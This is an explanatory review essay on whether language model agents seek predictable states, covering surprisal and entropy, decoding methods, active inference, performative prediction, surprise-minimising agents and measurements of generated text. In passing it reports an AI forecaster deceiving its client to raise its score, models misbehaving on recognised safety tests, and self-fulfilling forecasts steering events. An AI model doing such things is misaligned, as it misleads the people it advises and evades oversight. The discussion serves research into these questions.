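# Do language model agents drift toward states they find easy to predict?

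## What the claim says and how it could be tested

A large language model is a neural network that takes a passage of text and produces a probability for every token (a word or a piece of a word) that might come next. Developers train it on a very large body of human writing, adjusting it to give as much probability as possible to the tokens that actually came next. Much of what these models write is repetitive or typical, and some researchers suspect the reason may be that a system built to predict drifts toward whatever it predicts easily. The question matters more in practice now that companies run models as agents, which act on computers for long stretches with little supervision and have some influence over what they will have to predict next.

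*A case for LLMs as self predictors*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, makes a strong version of the claim. It treats language models as systems that act to minimise prediction error, with their outputs as actions that affect their later inputs, and proposes that over many tokens they gravitate toward tractable models of the world. Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023) had already raised a similar possibility in *Predictive Minds*. Drawing on active inference, a neuroscience theory in which perception and action both reduce prediction error, they suggested that models might come to change the world to fit their predictions once the effects of their actions fed back into them.

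Weaker versions of the idea follow almost from arithmetic alone, and evidence for them is easy to mistake for evidence of the strong version. Distinguishing the versions requires a few definitions.

### Surprisal, entropy and log loss

The surprisal of an event is minus the logarithm of its probability, and the term doesn't imply that the model feels surprise. In *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains*, Katz (2026) gives the example "The capital of France is". A competent model gives "Paris" a high probability, and so a low surprisal, while "Tokyo" gets a low probability and a high surprisal. With base-2 logarithms, surprisal is measured in bits. An event that is certain has a surprisal of zero, either result of a fair coin toss has one bit, and a one-in-a-thousand event has about ten.

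Entropy is average surprisal, with each outcome's surprisal weighted by its probability: H = −Σ p log p. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, define two such averages for language models. A model's entropy is the average surprisal it assigns to text it generates, and its log loss is the average surprisal it assigns to text that humans wrote.

Training lowers a model's log loss. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) explains that log loss is the sum of the entropy of human writing, which no model can change, and a term that measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. If that second term were zero, the model's own text would be statistically identical to human text, and its entropy would equal the model's log loss. Cao and colleagues call any model for which these two quantities are equal "entropy calibrated." A model with too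 little entropy is overconfident and tends to sound repetitive, while too much entropy tends to make its text incoherent.

Training on a large corpus produces a base model, which post-training then turns into an assistant or agent. Levine lists the usual stages of post-training: training to follow instructions and satisfy human preferences, training to shape the model's character, and reinforcement learning on mathematics and code whose results a program can check. Most of these stages reward something other than accurate prediction of human text. A narrow habit in a finished assistant is therefore weak evidence about what prediction training does, unless the base model also has that habit.

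### What happens when a model favours the likelier option

Suppose that in human writing a certain phrase is followed by "tea" nine times in ten and "coffee" once in ten, and that a model has learned these probabilities exactly. "Tea" then has a surprisal of 0.152 bits and "coffee" 3.322 bits. If the model draws its next word at random from these probabilities, its average surprisal is 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322 = 0.469 bits, the same as for human text. If it always writes "tea" instead, the average drops to 0.152 bits, about a third of the figure for human text, even though its probabilities are exactly right.

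Greedy decoding always takes the most probable next token, and its effect grows with the length of the text. Among all possible runs of 100 such phrases, the most probable is "tea" a hundred times, with a total surprisal of 15.2 bits. Human writers would produce that run about once in 38,000 attempts. An ordinary run contains "coffee" around ten times and has a total surprisal of about 47 bits. The most probable text is therefore not typical, and a procedure that searches for high probability tends to produce text that people seldom write.

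A setting called temperature allows choices between random drawing and greedy decoding. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) gives a formula in which the program divides the model's raw scores by the temperature before converting them to probabilities. This is equivalent to raising each original probability to the power of one over the temperature and rescaling the results to sum to 1. Temperatures below 1 sharpen the distribution, and temperatures above 1 flatten it. The figures for the tea example are as follows.

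| How the next word is chosen | Share of "tea" | Average surprisal under the original probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 2 | 75% | 0.944 bits |
| Temperature 1 | 90% | 0.469 bits |
| Temperature 0.5 | 98.8% | 0.191 bits |
| Greedy decoding | 100% | 0.152 bits |

Sharpening makes a model's output more predictable but makes the model worse at predicting human text. Taken as a model in its own right, the temperature-0.5 distribution has an entropy of only 0.095 bits, but its log loss on human text rises to 0.652 bits, because each "coffee" now adds more than six bits of loss. Cao and colleagues describe the same trade-off for the standard ways of suppressing improbable tokens, which lower entropy and raise log loss. Sharpening therefore works against the training objective, at least when the model has learned its probabilities well.

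### How an agent's actions return to it as input

While a base model is in training, its predictions don't affect what text comes next, because the corpus supplies that text. *From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) stresses that a model whose outputs never affect its later inputs has no incentive to represent the consequences of what it produces.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, a software agent from OpenAI, works. The user's request goes into a prompt, and the model responds with either a final answer or a request to use a tool, such as a command that prints a file's contents. The surrounding program runs the command, adds the tool request and its output to the end of the prompt, and queries the model again, so each new prompt begins with the whole of the previous one. This cycle can repeat for hundreds of tool calls. When the text grows too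 long, the program replaces it with a shorter list of items that represents the conversation so far.

The agent's context therefore fills with text the model wrote and replies from the environment. The model can influence its later input directly, because it will reread its own text, and indirectly, by changing the environment. For example, an agent that deletes a file will get a different reply when it next tries to open it.

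### Three claims and the evidence each would need

The weakest claim is that models produce text more probable than real text. To test it, researchers can have a model continue the openings of human documents, then use the same model to measure the average surprisal of its continuations and the human ones. Holtzman and colleagues made this comparison with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and argued that good generated text should score close to human text. Lower average surprisal for the generated continuations would support the claim, while equal or higher surprisal would count against it. The temperature has to be 1, because at other settings the result may only reflect the arithmetic in the table. A positive result would apply only to the model's outputs and would not show that anything changes as the model goes on writing, let alone that it steers toward anything.

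Passive narrowing is the claim that a model's outputs become more predictable over time because it conditions on its own earlier output, without aiming to be predictable. A perfect predictor of human text, sampled at temperature 1, could not show this effect, because its output would be statistically the same as human text and would narrow its predictions no more than human text does. Some departure has to come first, such as a low temperature or a habit from post-training, which then grows as the model conditions on text that reflects it. Falling entropy over a long passage is poor evidence by itself, because any long context, whoever wrote it, can make the next word easier to predict by fixing the topic and the names.

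The better comparison holds the model and the task fixed and changes who wrote the text in the context. G. and Lindsey had five models answer the same twenty prompts, then measured each model's next-token entropy as it read every model's answers. This design guards against the possibility that one model's prose is easier for every model to predict. If passive narrowing occurs, entropy should be lower on a model's own text than on comparable text by others, and the gap should widen as more of its own text accumulates. If entropy fell equally for both, context length or subject matter would explain the drop. G. and Lindsey did not test agents, whose own words alternate with large amounts of tool output, and they say the effect could differ there.

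The strong claim, active predictability seeking, is that an agent chooses actions *because* they make later observations easier to predict. Most of the difficulty is in defining "because". *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes that a system aims at an outcome only if it would act differently when its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to fit a pipe blocks the water perfectly, but it fails this test because it would not change if the pipe were wider. A mouse that runs right because the cheese is usually there passes, since it will run left once it learns that someone has moved the cheese.

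A version of this test for language models might give an agent two tools that serve its task equally well, one returning nearly the same text every time and the other returning varied text. If the agent mostly uses the constant tool, the experimenter then swaps the tools' behaviour. If the agent switches to the tool that now returns constant text, predictability explains at least part of its preference. If it keeps using the old tool, the cause is more likely habit, or a preference for that tool's name or place in the list. The agent needs a chance to learn of the swap. Kenton and colleagues note that a policy frozen after training will generally not adapt to a changed world, which is why they often count the training process as part of the agent. A language model can at least respond to new information in its context.

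Evidence would be stronger if the agent gave something up for predictability. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, built a very small test of this kind for learning algorithms. It was motivated by systems that recommend content and are scored on how well they predict clicks. Such a system can improve its score by predicting better or by making its audience easier to predict. In the test, a learner guesses two random numbers that both average zero, so the best guess for each is zero. But a guess above 0.5 for one of them removes the variation in the other at the next step, which makes that step easier to predict. Such a guess adds a little over 0.25 to the expected squared error now, so a learner that minimizes only its current error has no reason to make it.

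Krueger and colleagues also distinguish between incentives that are present, revealed and pursued. An incentive is present if the behaviour would improve performance, revealed if the learner would pick up the behaviour given enough capacity and experience, and pursued if the learner actually acts on it. The distinction matters for negative results, because an agent that ignores predictability in a complicated environment may have no tendency to seek it, or may have failed to work out which actions would increase it. Tests this simple are appealing because they make the second explanation less likely.

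Confusing two kinds of uncertainty can spoil any of these experiments. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a model's uncertainty about its own output from its uncertainty about how the environment will respond. An agent may be almost certain that it will type a command to roll a die but have no idea what number will come up. Averaging surprisal over the whole transcript mixes the two, so low values on the agent's own words could hide high values on the replies. Active seeking concerns the replies. In Levine's account, its extreme case is a system that minimises expected surprise against its own predictions and so ends up in a dark, quiet room. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* discusses the opposite failure, the "noisy TV problem", in which an agent rewarded for surprise fixates on meaningless noise.

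### Why repetition cannot decide between them

People usually cite four phenomena as evidence. Repetition means that the same words or phrases recur within one text, sometimes endlessly. Mode collapse means that a model keeps giving nearly the same few answers where many would do. Model collapse, as *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) defines it, means that models perform worse as developers train successive generations on more and more AI-generated data. An agent loop is a run of identical actions; *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) counts one when an agent calls the same tool with identical arguments for at least three consecutive turns.

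These terms are easy to confuse. *Position* (2025), a paper on how researchers use the term "model collapse", lists eight definitions drawn from 28 publications. According to *Context Collapse* (2026), one of the eight is sometimes also called "mode collapse". Model collapse happens across rounds of training, so it doesn't bear directly on what a single agent does during a task.

If an agent runs the same failing command four times, the error message is easy to predict by the fourth attempt, whatever caused the loop, because repetition itself lowers surprisal. Repetition can also be sensible, as when an agent waiting for a long job to finish keeps checking its status.

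One rival explanation is that the agent is imitating its context. Human text is full of lists and refrains, so a model learns that a pattern that has occurred three times will probably occur a fourth. This can lead to passive narrowing when the pattern is the agent's own, but a model may equally copy a pattern introduced by a user or a tool. An experimenter could test this explanation by rewording the history while keeping its facts the same. If the agent then stops looping, it was continuing a pattern in the wording.

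An agent that lacks skill would produce the same transcript, because it repeats what it has already tried when it has no better idea. This explanation predicts more looping on harder tasks and less in more capable models. *LLM-WikiRace Benchmark* (2026), which has models navigate between Wikipedia pages, reports signs of both. A useful hint should end a loop caused by lack of skill, but it should have much less effect on an agent that liked the loop for its predictability.

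An agent might also repeat a cautious stock reply because post-training rewarded such replies and penalized failed experiments. In that case, the reply's predictability would be incidental. Researchers could test this by changing which answers earn the reward while keeping their predictability the same, then checking whether the model's choices track reward or predictability.

Several of these causes can operate at once, which makes an agent's choices hard to interpret. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) studies games in which language models weigh their own payoff against the interests of others. Its statistical model has a term for what the agent values and separate terms for short-sighted planning, inconsistent selection, occasional lapses and a tendency to repeat the previous action. The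 paper estimates these terms together because, without the last one, a mechanical habit of repetition could be mistaken for a preference.

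## Theory: does training to predict give a reason to seek predictable states?

The main argument that predictors seek predictable states comes from neuroscience. A living thing survives only while its temperature, blood sugar and so on stay within narrow limits, and the theory of active inference treats any departure from those limits as a surprise. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* (Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues, 2013) describes two ways for an organism to reduce surprise. It can revise its predictions to fit what it senses, which is perception, or act to make what it senses fit its predictions. In this theory, a thirsty person predicts that they are drinking, senses that they are not, and removes the mismatch by finding water. In practice, the theory uses free energy, an upper bound on surprise that is easier to compute.

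If language models worked the same way, their training would lead them to actively seek predictable states. Likelihood training gives a model a strong tendency to reduce prediction error, and a model that could act would also use its actions to reduce it.

### The dark room objection

Critics of active inference ask why an animal that avoids surprise doesn't find a dark, silent room and stay there. *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) discusses the standard reply, that surprise depends on what the agent expects. H(s) is the entropy of the sensations, and a dark room makes it very low. H(s|m) is the average surprise of those sensations to an agent with model m. It can be high in the same room because most animals expect food, movement and company, although some cave animals expect darkness and live in it.

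Suppose an animal expects to be in the dark 1% of the time. Each hour of darkness then has a surprisal of 6.64 bits, even if the darkness never changes, and each hour of light has about 0.01 bits. The darkness stays this surprising only while the animal's expectation stays at 1%. An animal that learned from experience would soon raise that figure, and the darkness would stop being surprising.

The reply therefore needs some expectations that experience can't revise. Sun and Firestone, in *The Dark Room Problem* (2020), doubt that the theory can just assume them. Hunger doesn't solve the problem, because a person in a dark room can predict perfectly well that they will get hungrier. An unrevisable prediction such as "I drink when I'm thirsty" would make the person leave, but people on a religious fast seem to revise that prediction. And if theorists may add any prediction they need, including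 "I don't stay in dark rooms", the theory explains nothing because it fits every possible behaviour. Friston accepts part of this in the 2012 article, where he calls the principle a deliberate tautology, like the one in natural selection that links fitness to survival.

Defenders have tried to say more about where the stubborn expectations come from. Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark, in *Controlled Optimism*, argue that some predictions about the body have high precision (roughly, confidence) from birth, while others gain it through habit or from parents and peers. Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020), in *Curious Inferences*, argue that an agent reducing its error over the long term will act out of curiosity and so leave the room. Sims (2017), in *The Problems with Prediction*, points out that leaving the room isn't enough, because an animal that sought only what it expected might also ignore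 a windfall. Sims quotes other critics who ask whether someone who has always been poor should refuse a winning lottery ticket.

The reply may not apply well to language models. Their expectations shift quickly with context, so repetition soon stops being surprising. A model that did try to reduce surprise might lack the fixed expectations that supposedly drive animals out of dark rooms.

Murray-Smith, Williamson and Stein (2024), in *Active Inference and Human-Computer Interaction*, also note that "surprise" in this literature means both unexpected and undesirable. In their example, a person is "surprised" by a body temperature of 35°C and acts to avoid it. A probability distribution represents an active inference agent's preferences. Showing that animals seek the states they prefer therefore does little to show whether a predictor would seek states with low surprisal in the ordinary sense.

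The two aims also differ mathematically. Schwartenbeck and colleagues score a plan by the relative entropy, or KL divergence, between p, the distribution of outcomes the plan is expected to produce, and q, the distribution the agent prefers. KL(p‖q) = Σ p log(p/q) is the average extra surprisal from predicting with q when outcomes follow p, and it is zero only when the two are the same. The plan's score is minus this divergence, which equals the entropy of the outcomes plus their average utility, where an outcome's utility is the logarithm of its preferred probability. If two plans have the same average utility, the entropy term gives the one with more varied outcomes a higher score.

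If an agent's preferences put 90% on tea and 10% on coffee, always having tea gives a divergence of 0.152 bits. Having coffee one time in ten gives a divergence of zero, so it is the better plan by this measure. But always having tea is more predictable and has lower average surprisal. An agent that minimises plain surprisal therefore loses the variety that an agent matching the distribution would keep.

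### Language models and the missing loop

Kulveit and colleagues find that language models already fit most of the active inference scheme. They compare training to perception because both adjust an internal model until it predicts its input well. They count a model's output as action because the text ends up on web pages, gives people plans to carry out, feeds other software and affects how people think. Some of these effects then appear in the public text that developers collect for later training.

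What the models lack is a fast loop from action back to perception. An animal senses the effects of its movements at once. Developers, at the time of the paper, trained a new base model about once a year, and the old model's actions mostly had no influence on the new one's training. Kulveit and colleagues list three ways the loop could close, from loosest to tightest:

- Developers train the next model on data that includes the old model's published output.
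- They fine-tune later versions of a model on its conversations with users.
- The model learns continuously, with its own outputs and users' responses as the training signal.

They add that successive models would have to be similar enough to "self-identify" with one another. Once the loop closes, they expect the drive to change the world to appear even if nobody tries to make models more like agents.

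This expectation rests mostly on the analogy with animals. Active inference assumes that one quantity drives both learning and action. To apply that to a language model, one would need to identify a training update that strengthens an action *because* the action led to more predictable input, and the paper doesn't. It does note that a model reading its own context or searching the web already has a small version of the loop between action and input, which matters much more now that models work as agents.

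The view of language models as self-predictors relies on this smaller loop. It treats each token as a claim about which world best fits the context, and it assigns the model no reward or utility function. On this view, an action is a belief that becomes more likely to come true when the predictor holds it. For example, believing "I will pick up that glass" sets the arm in motion. A goal is something the predictor expects to happen but that depends on its actions, such as being hydrated. The sunrise is not a goal, because it will happen whatever the predictor does. The "tractable" worlds toward which models supposedly drift are those that are coherent and manageable to model.

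Supporters use the idea of a pull toward predictable states to explain why a model sometimes recognises a safety test as artificial and misbehaves anyway. They say the scene is set up so that misbehaviour is the natural next step. That may well be right, but a model that just continued the text in a likely way would do the same without any such pull. The two accounts imply different behaviour only where the likelier continuation is also harder to predict.

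A tractable world also may not be a predictable one. A fair die is simple to model, but each roll has a surprisal of 2.58 bits, which better modelling can't reduce. The self-predictor view has no full mathematical formulation yet, so it leaves open whether a model should prefer a room with a die to a room with a complicated but regular clock.

### What likelihood training rewards

The case against starts from the fact that the corpus fixes the training text, whatever the model predicts. The training loss on a document is its total surprisal,

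L(θ) = −Σ log p_θ(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}),

where θ stands for the model's adjustable parameters and the x's are the tokens of the document. Training changes θ in whatever direction lowers the loss. Since no change to θ can alter the x's, the only way to lower the loss is to predict them better. If the text did depend on the model, the gradient would have a second term for the effect of changing the text, and an incentive to produce easy text could enter there. Ordinary likelihood training has no such term.

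Suppose nine documents in ten open with a story, whose next 20 tokens have 3 bits of surprisal each, and one in ten opens with an alphabetical list, whose next 20 tokens have 0.1 bits each. A writer who wanted to keep total surprisal low would always open with the list. The list opening has 3.3 bits of surprisal instead of 0.15, but the next 20 tokens have 58 fewer bits in total. Likelihood training does not reward a model for that reduction. A model that put more than a tenth of its probability on the list would have a higher average loss than one that put exactly a tenth on it, because only one in ten training documents opens with a list.

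Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, call a predictor myopic if it makes each output the best prediction possible and doesn't choose early outputs to make later ones easier to predict. A myopic model would open with the list one time in ten. It also wouldn't turn the world into a supercomputer to predict better, though they mention that it might do so while predicting an agent that would. An assistant could therefore act out a character that likes predictable surroundings even if the underlying predictor has no such preference.

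Myopia applies only to a model's outputs. In the usual architecture, errors on later tokens also adjust the computations a model performs at earlier positions, so it can learn to prepare information it will need later. This helps it predict the same fixed text, but doesn't reward it for writing text that is easier to predict.

This argument shows that training gives no reason to seek easy text, but it doesn't rule out that a trained model will seek it anyway. One possibility Hubinger and colleagues list is that a language model is an agent that maximises its long-run predictive accuracy. Such an agent would do best by giving exactly the same predictions as a myopic model on text it cannot influence, so the two would have equal training losses. They would differ only after deployment, when outputs start to affect inputs. Hubinger and colleagues think developers have a better chance of getting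 a model that pursues prediction than one that pursues most other objectives, because prediction is simple. But they still treat myopia as an assumption, which seems right.

### Forecasts that change their own outcomes

Predictions made outside a fixed corpus can affect what they predict. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call such predictions performative. In their example, a bank that judges an applicant likely to default charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. The usual response is to retrain the model as new data comes in.

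Perdomo and colleagues distinguish performative stability from performative optimality. A model is performatively stable if it has the lowest loss on the data that its own use produces, so retraining on that data would leave it unchanged. It is performatively optimal if no other model would have a lower loss when each is evaluated on the data that its own use would produce.

They illustrate the difference with a biased coin. A feature X is either +1 or −1. The model predicts heads with probability ½ + θX, while the true probability is ½ + μX + εθX. Here μ measures how much X directly affects the true probability, and ε measures how much the prediction affects it. The stable value of θ is μ/(1 − ε), and the optimal value is μ/(1 − 2ε). With μ and ε both at 0.2 and X at +1, the results are as follows.

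| Model | Predicted chance of heads | True chance of heads | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to the coin before any influence | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| Stable, after repeated retraining | 75% | 75% | 0.1875 |
| Optimal | 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.1833 |

Retraining moves the prediction from 70% to 74%, then 74.8%, and on toward 75%, where it stops because the prediction is accurate. The optimal model overstates the chance of heads by almost seven points. This pushes the coin further from even, which makes it easier to predict, and that gain outweighs the inaccuracy. This is a small example of active predictability seeking, and it requires the extra gradient term that ordinary training lacks.

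Retraining also made the coin more predictable than it was at the start, without any aim to do so. But this depends on the sign of ε. If people react against the prediction, so that ε is −0.2, retraining settles at 66.7% and the coin becomes less predictable. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) makes the general point that a prediction can undermine itself as well as fulfil itself. Feedback from a model's actions to its training data, such as Kulveit and colleagues describe, could therefore make the world more or less predictable.

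*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) studies the same problem for forecasts that are scored for accuracy. One of the scores it considers is the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, which is what likelihood training maximises. In the paper's example, a newspaper prints an AI's forecast of the chance of a bank run, and readers withdraw their money partly because of the forecast. Under the paper's assumptions about how readers respond, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each match the chance of a run that results from printing them.

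A forecaster that picked among these three by expected score would avoid 60%, which leaves 0.971 bits of uncertainty. The other two leave 0.469 bits each, so it would be indifferent between a bank that will probably survive and one that will probably fail. Repeated retraining instead takes the latest outcomes as given in each round. In this example, a first forecast below 60% leads down to 10% and one above 60% leads up to 90%. Retraining also moves away from the least predictable of the three, but it does so because readers' reactions amplify small departures from 60%. With other reactions, the middle forecast could have been the stable one. Oesterheld and colleagues consider retraining safer because the starting point, not the score, determines which self-fulfilling forecast emerges.

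Forecasters can also steer the people they advise. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, repeats an example in which a client wants a good outcome and can choose between two actions, one with a 50% chance of success and the other with 25%. An honest adviser would lead the client to the first action and score −1 bit on average. If the adviser instead claims that the first action succeeds only 20% of the time, the client picks the second, and the adviser's average score rises to −0.81 bits because an outcome with a 25% chance is easier to predict than one with a 50% chance. The false claim goes unpenalized because the client never tries the first action. Hudson proves that this incentive to mislead disappears if the client uses two advisers and scores each on how far it beats the other, because a more predictable outcome then helps both equally.

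All this assumes a forecaster that already cares about its score after deployment. Hudson gives four ways such a forecaster could arise even if no gradient runs through the effects of its predictions. It might search over possible predictions and choose the one with the best expected score. Something other than gradients, such as economic competition, might select among models. A model trained on historical data might generalise badly when it first has influence. Or developers might build powerful models by a method that doesn't use gradients. The first and third seem the most relevant to language model agents, and both depend on what a trained model has learned, which only experiments can determine.

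### An agent built to avoid surprise

Researchers can also reward an agent directly for reaching predictable states. *SMiRL* (Berseth, Geng and colleagues, 2019) does this with reinforcement learning. The agent keeps a statistical model of the states it has visited in the current episode. When it reaches a new state s, it receives a reward of log p(s), the log-probability of s under that model, and then updates the model to include s. The policy takes the model's current statistics as input along with the state, so the agent can learn to take actions that change which states will count as familiar later.

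These agents learn to act when the environment keeps changing around them. In Tetris, where pieces keep falling, the most familiar board is nearly empty, so the agent learned to clear rows. It played almost perfectly and never died, doing about as well as an agent rewarded directly for staying alive. In two scenarios based on the game Doom, the agent learned to dodge fireballs. A simulated humanoid learned to brace itself at the edge of a cliff, while agents rewarded for novelty learned to jump off.

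The agents could also accept surprise now to avoid it later. In a maze with pursuing enemies, a safe room lay behind doors whose positions changed each episode. Finding the doors meant passing through unfamiliar states, and the trained agent did so because the safe room was calm for the rest of the episode. If reaching the room adds 20 bits of surprisal and being there removes 1 bit per step, the trip lowers total surprisal once the agent has spent more than 20 steps in the room. The agent only found this strategy when a bonus for exploration was added to the reward for familiarity.

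Berseth and colleagues chose environments that become more disordered when the agent does nothing. In environments that remain stable, they say, an agent that minimizes surprise may find a trivial way to keep surprise low, as in the dark room problem. They expected the agent to do poorly on most Atari games for that reason. They also note that its behaviour depends heavily on which observations the designer includes, since it can only avoid surprises it can observe.

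So surprise minimisation can produce capable behaviour, and the dark room is what it looks like in a quiet environment. In tests, a language model agent that sought predictability might spend its time tidying, blocking interruptions or looking for a calmer place to work, and its early actions might be quite varied. But the capable behaviour came from an explicit reward for familiar states and a training method that gives actions credit for their later consequences, and likelihood training has neither.

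### Rewards and the pull of a reference model

Post-training often does use reinforcement learning, which trains the model on the consequences of its own outputs. A common version rewards good outputs and penalizes the model for moving away from a reference model, usually the model as it was before this stage. Hubinger and colleagues regard this as one way to condition a predictive model, alongside prompting. The penalty pulls the model toward the reference model's behavior, which is mathematically different from a pull toward predictable states.

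Write π_ref(a) for the reference model's probability of output a, π(a) for the new model's probability, r(a) for the reward, and β for the strength of the penalty. Training maximises

Σ π(a) r(a) − β KL(π‖π_ref).

Now define Z = Σ π_ref(a) exp(r(a)/β) and π\*(a) = π_ref(a) exp(r(a)/β) / Z, using natural logarithms throughout. Substituting these into the objective turns it into

β log Z − β KL(π‖π\*).

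The first term doesn't depend on π. The second is never positive and is zero only when π equals π\*. So the best policy is π\*, the reference model with each probability multiplied by exp(r/β) and the results rescaled to sum to 1. Its value is β log Z.

If every reward is zero, each multiplier is 1 and the best policy is the reference model itself, not a policy that always produces the reference model's most probable output. If the reference model outputs "tea" 90% of the time and "coffee" 10% of the time, the best policy does the same, and a model that always output "tea" would be penalized. Any narrowing at the optimum has to come from the rewards, for example from a reward that is higher for text the reference model already gives high probability. Researchers have measured losses of variety after post-training, but the penalty alone doesn't imply such losses.

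For an agent that takes many steps, the reward r(a) gives way to Q(s,a), the immediate reward for action a in situation s plus the expected value of the situation that follows. The value of a situation is then

V(s) = β log Σ π_ref(a|s) exp(Q(s,a)/β).

Suppose β is 0.5 and the task ends after one action, with a reward of 1 for the good action and 0 for any other. If the reference model takes the good action half the time, V is 0.5 × log(0.5 × e² + 0.5), or about 0.72. If it takes the good action only 5% of the time, V is about 0.14. The second situation has a lower value, even though the same reward is available, because the agent must either depart far from the reference model and incur the penalty, or usually miss the reward. The optimal policy is a compromise that takes the good action 28% of the time, compared with 88% in the first situation.

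The agent also acts on this difference before it reaches either situation. If the two situations are behind two doors that the reference model opens equally often, the trained agent chooses the door to the first situation 76% of the time. This is in a sense a preference for the familiar, because the agent favours situations where its old habits work well.

Predictable behaviour alone doesn't make V high, though. If the reference takes an unrewarded action 99.9% of the time, its behaviour is very predictable, but V is only about 0.003. If there are no rewards anywhere, V is zero in every situation, so the agent has no reason to prefer regular situations to chaotic ones. The effect also weakens as the penalty gets smaller. With β at 0.1, the two values in the example rise to 0.93 and 0.70.

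The formula also doesn't reward predictable observations. Suppose the first door leads to a room where a die is rolled after every action, and the second to a room where the screen never changes. As long as the die doesn't affect the rewards, the agent still picks the first door 76% of the time. An agent that sought predictable observations would lean toward the second. Experiments could therefore separate a tendency toward familiar actions from a tendency toward predictable observations by pairing a familiar action with varied replies and an unfamiliar action with constant ones. If the familiar action also had the constant replies, both tendencies would favor the same choice.

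## Measurements of long generated text: surprise can rise as well as fall

If likelihood training doesn't push a model toward predictable text, the text a base model generates should be about as surprising as the human writing it learned from. Researchers have tested this since 2019. Generated text is too predictable when the program choosing the tokens favours likely ones. When it samples from the model's unmodified probabilities instead, the text tends to get harder to predict as it goes on.

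### Early results with GPT-2

Holtzman and colleagues had a version of GPT-2 with 762 million parameters continue the openings of web documents, in passages of up to 200 tokens. They compared several decoding methods:

- Beam search extends several candidate texts at once and keeps the most probable, so it usually gets closer than greedy decoding to the most probable text overall.
- Top-k sampling draws only from the k likeliest tokens.
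- Nucleus sampling, or top-p, draws only from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p.

They reported perplexity, which is 2 raised to the power of the average surprisal in bits. A perplexity of 8 means an average surprisal of 3 bits, the same as choosing among eight equally likely tokens. They counted a text as looping if it ended with a phrase repeated at least three times.

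| Source of the text | Perplexity | Average surprisal | Texts that loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 1.48 | 0.57 bits | 28.94% |
| Greedy decoding | 1.50 | 0.58 bits | 73.66% |
| Top-k, k = 40, temperature 0.7 | 3.48 | 1.80 bits | 8.86% |
| Top-k, k = 40 | 6.88 | 2.78 bits | 0.78% |
| Temperature 0.9 | 10.25 | 3.36 bits | 0.66% |
| Human writers | 12.38 | 3.63 bits | 0.28% |
| Nucleus, p = 0.95 | 13.13 | 3.71 bits | 0.36% |
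| Unmodified sampling | 22.73 | 4.51 bits | 0.22% |

Greedy decoding and beam search produced text with less than a sixth of the surprisal of human writing. When used to continue a news story about English-speaking unicorns, beam search soon repeated the name of a Mexican university over and over. Holtzman and colleagues conjecture that human text is less probable because people avoid stating the obvious. That may be part of the reason, but the tea and coffee example shows that ordinary variation would keep people from writing the most probable text even if they didn't avoid the obvious.

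Ordinary variation can't explain the last row. A perfect predictor sampled at temperature 1 would match the human figure, and GPT-2 overshot it by 0.88 bits. Holtzman and colleagues blame the tail of the distribution, where tens of thousands of very unlikely tokens together get too much probability. Once the program draws one of them, the model continues from a context unlike anything people write, and its next predictions get worse. In one continuation of a story about stranded whales, the model made up the word "umidauda" and described a migration of them.

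The claim that models produce text more probable than real text does not hold for GPT-2 at temperature 1, the setting at which the test is fair. It is guaranteed to hold for greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token.

### What happens as the text gets longer

Averages over 200 tokens don't show whether surprisal changes along the way. In *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models*, Braverman, Chen and colleagues (2019) measured entropy at each position, averaged over more than 500 freely sampled texts. GPT-2 had a perplexity of 23.7 (4.57 bits) on real text, but the equivalent figure for its own text was 61.2 (5.94 bits) by the 700th token. Three other models also drifted upward, though one only went from 28.1 to 34.7. The baseline for GPT-2 is approximate because its training and test data weren't public, so the researchers used several New York Times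 articles instead.

In *Mirostat*, Basu, Ramachandran and colleagues (2020) found drift in both directions with a smaller GPT-2 and texts of 900 tokens. When k or p was small, surprisal fell as the text grew and repetition increased, which they call the boredom trap. When k or p was large, surprisal rose and the text became incoherent (the confusion trap). At intermediate settings surprisal levelled off, as it did in human text. In one example with p at 0.4, surprisal averaged 1.47 bits and the model kept repeating a sentence about Alan Turing's work on a naval cipher. With p at 1 (no truncation), it averaged 6.34 bits and the text became nonsense about the Birmingham police. The human continuation averaged 5.29 bits.

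The boredom trap looks like passive narrowing. Truncation makes the text a little too predictable, the model conditions on that text, and its later output becomes even more predictable, partly because repeating a phrase makes the model more likely to repeat it again. But the evidence is thin. Basu and colleagues averaged ten texts per setting, all continuing the same passage, and compared them with a single human text. They also didn't measure how predictable the model found equally long passages by other writers, a comparison that would isolate the effect of the model's own words.

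### Entropy calibration in larger models

GPT-2 was a weak model, so better models might not drift. Cao and colleagues tested this with 19 base models from four families (Pythia, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5), ranging from 410 million to 72 billion parameters. Each model continued human-written Wikipedia articles, stories from a Reddit writing forum, and solutions to programming problems. It received the first 128 tokens of each text, plus the writing prompt or programming problem if there was one, and generated up to 1,024 tokens. The study used 5,000 examples for each combination of model and dataset.

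To check whether the models were entropy calibrated, Cao and colleagues compared their entropy on generated text with their log loss on human text at each token position. The log loss stayed level or fell slightly as the texts went on. The entropy started close to the log loss and then rose. This is the opposite of passive narrowing, and it happened in models far more capable than GPT-2.

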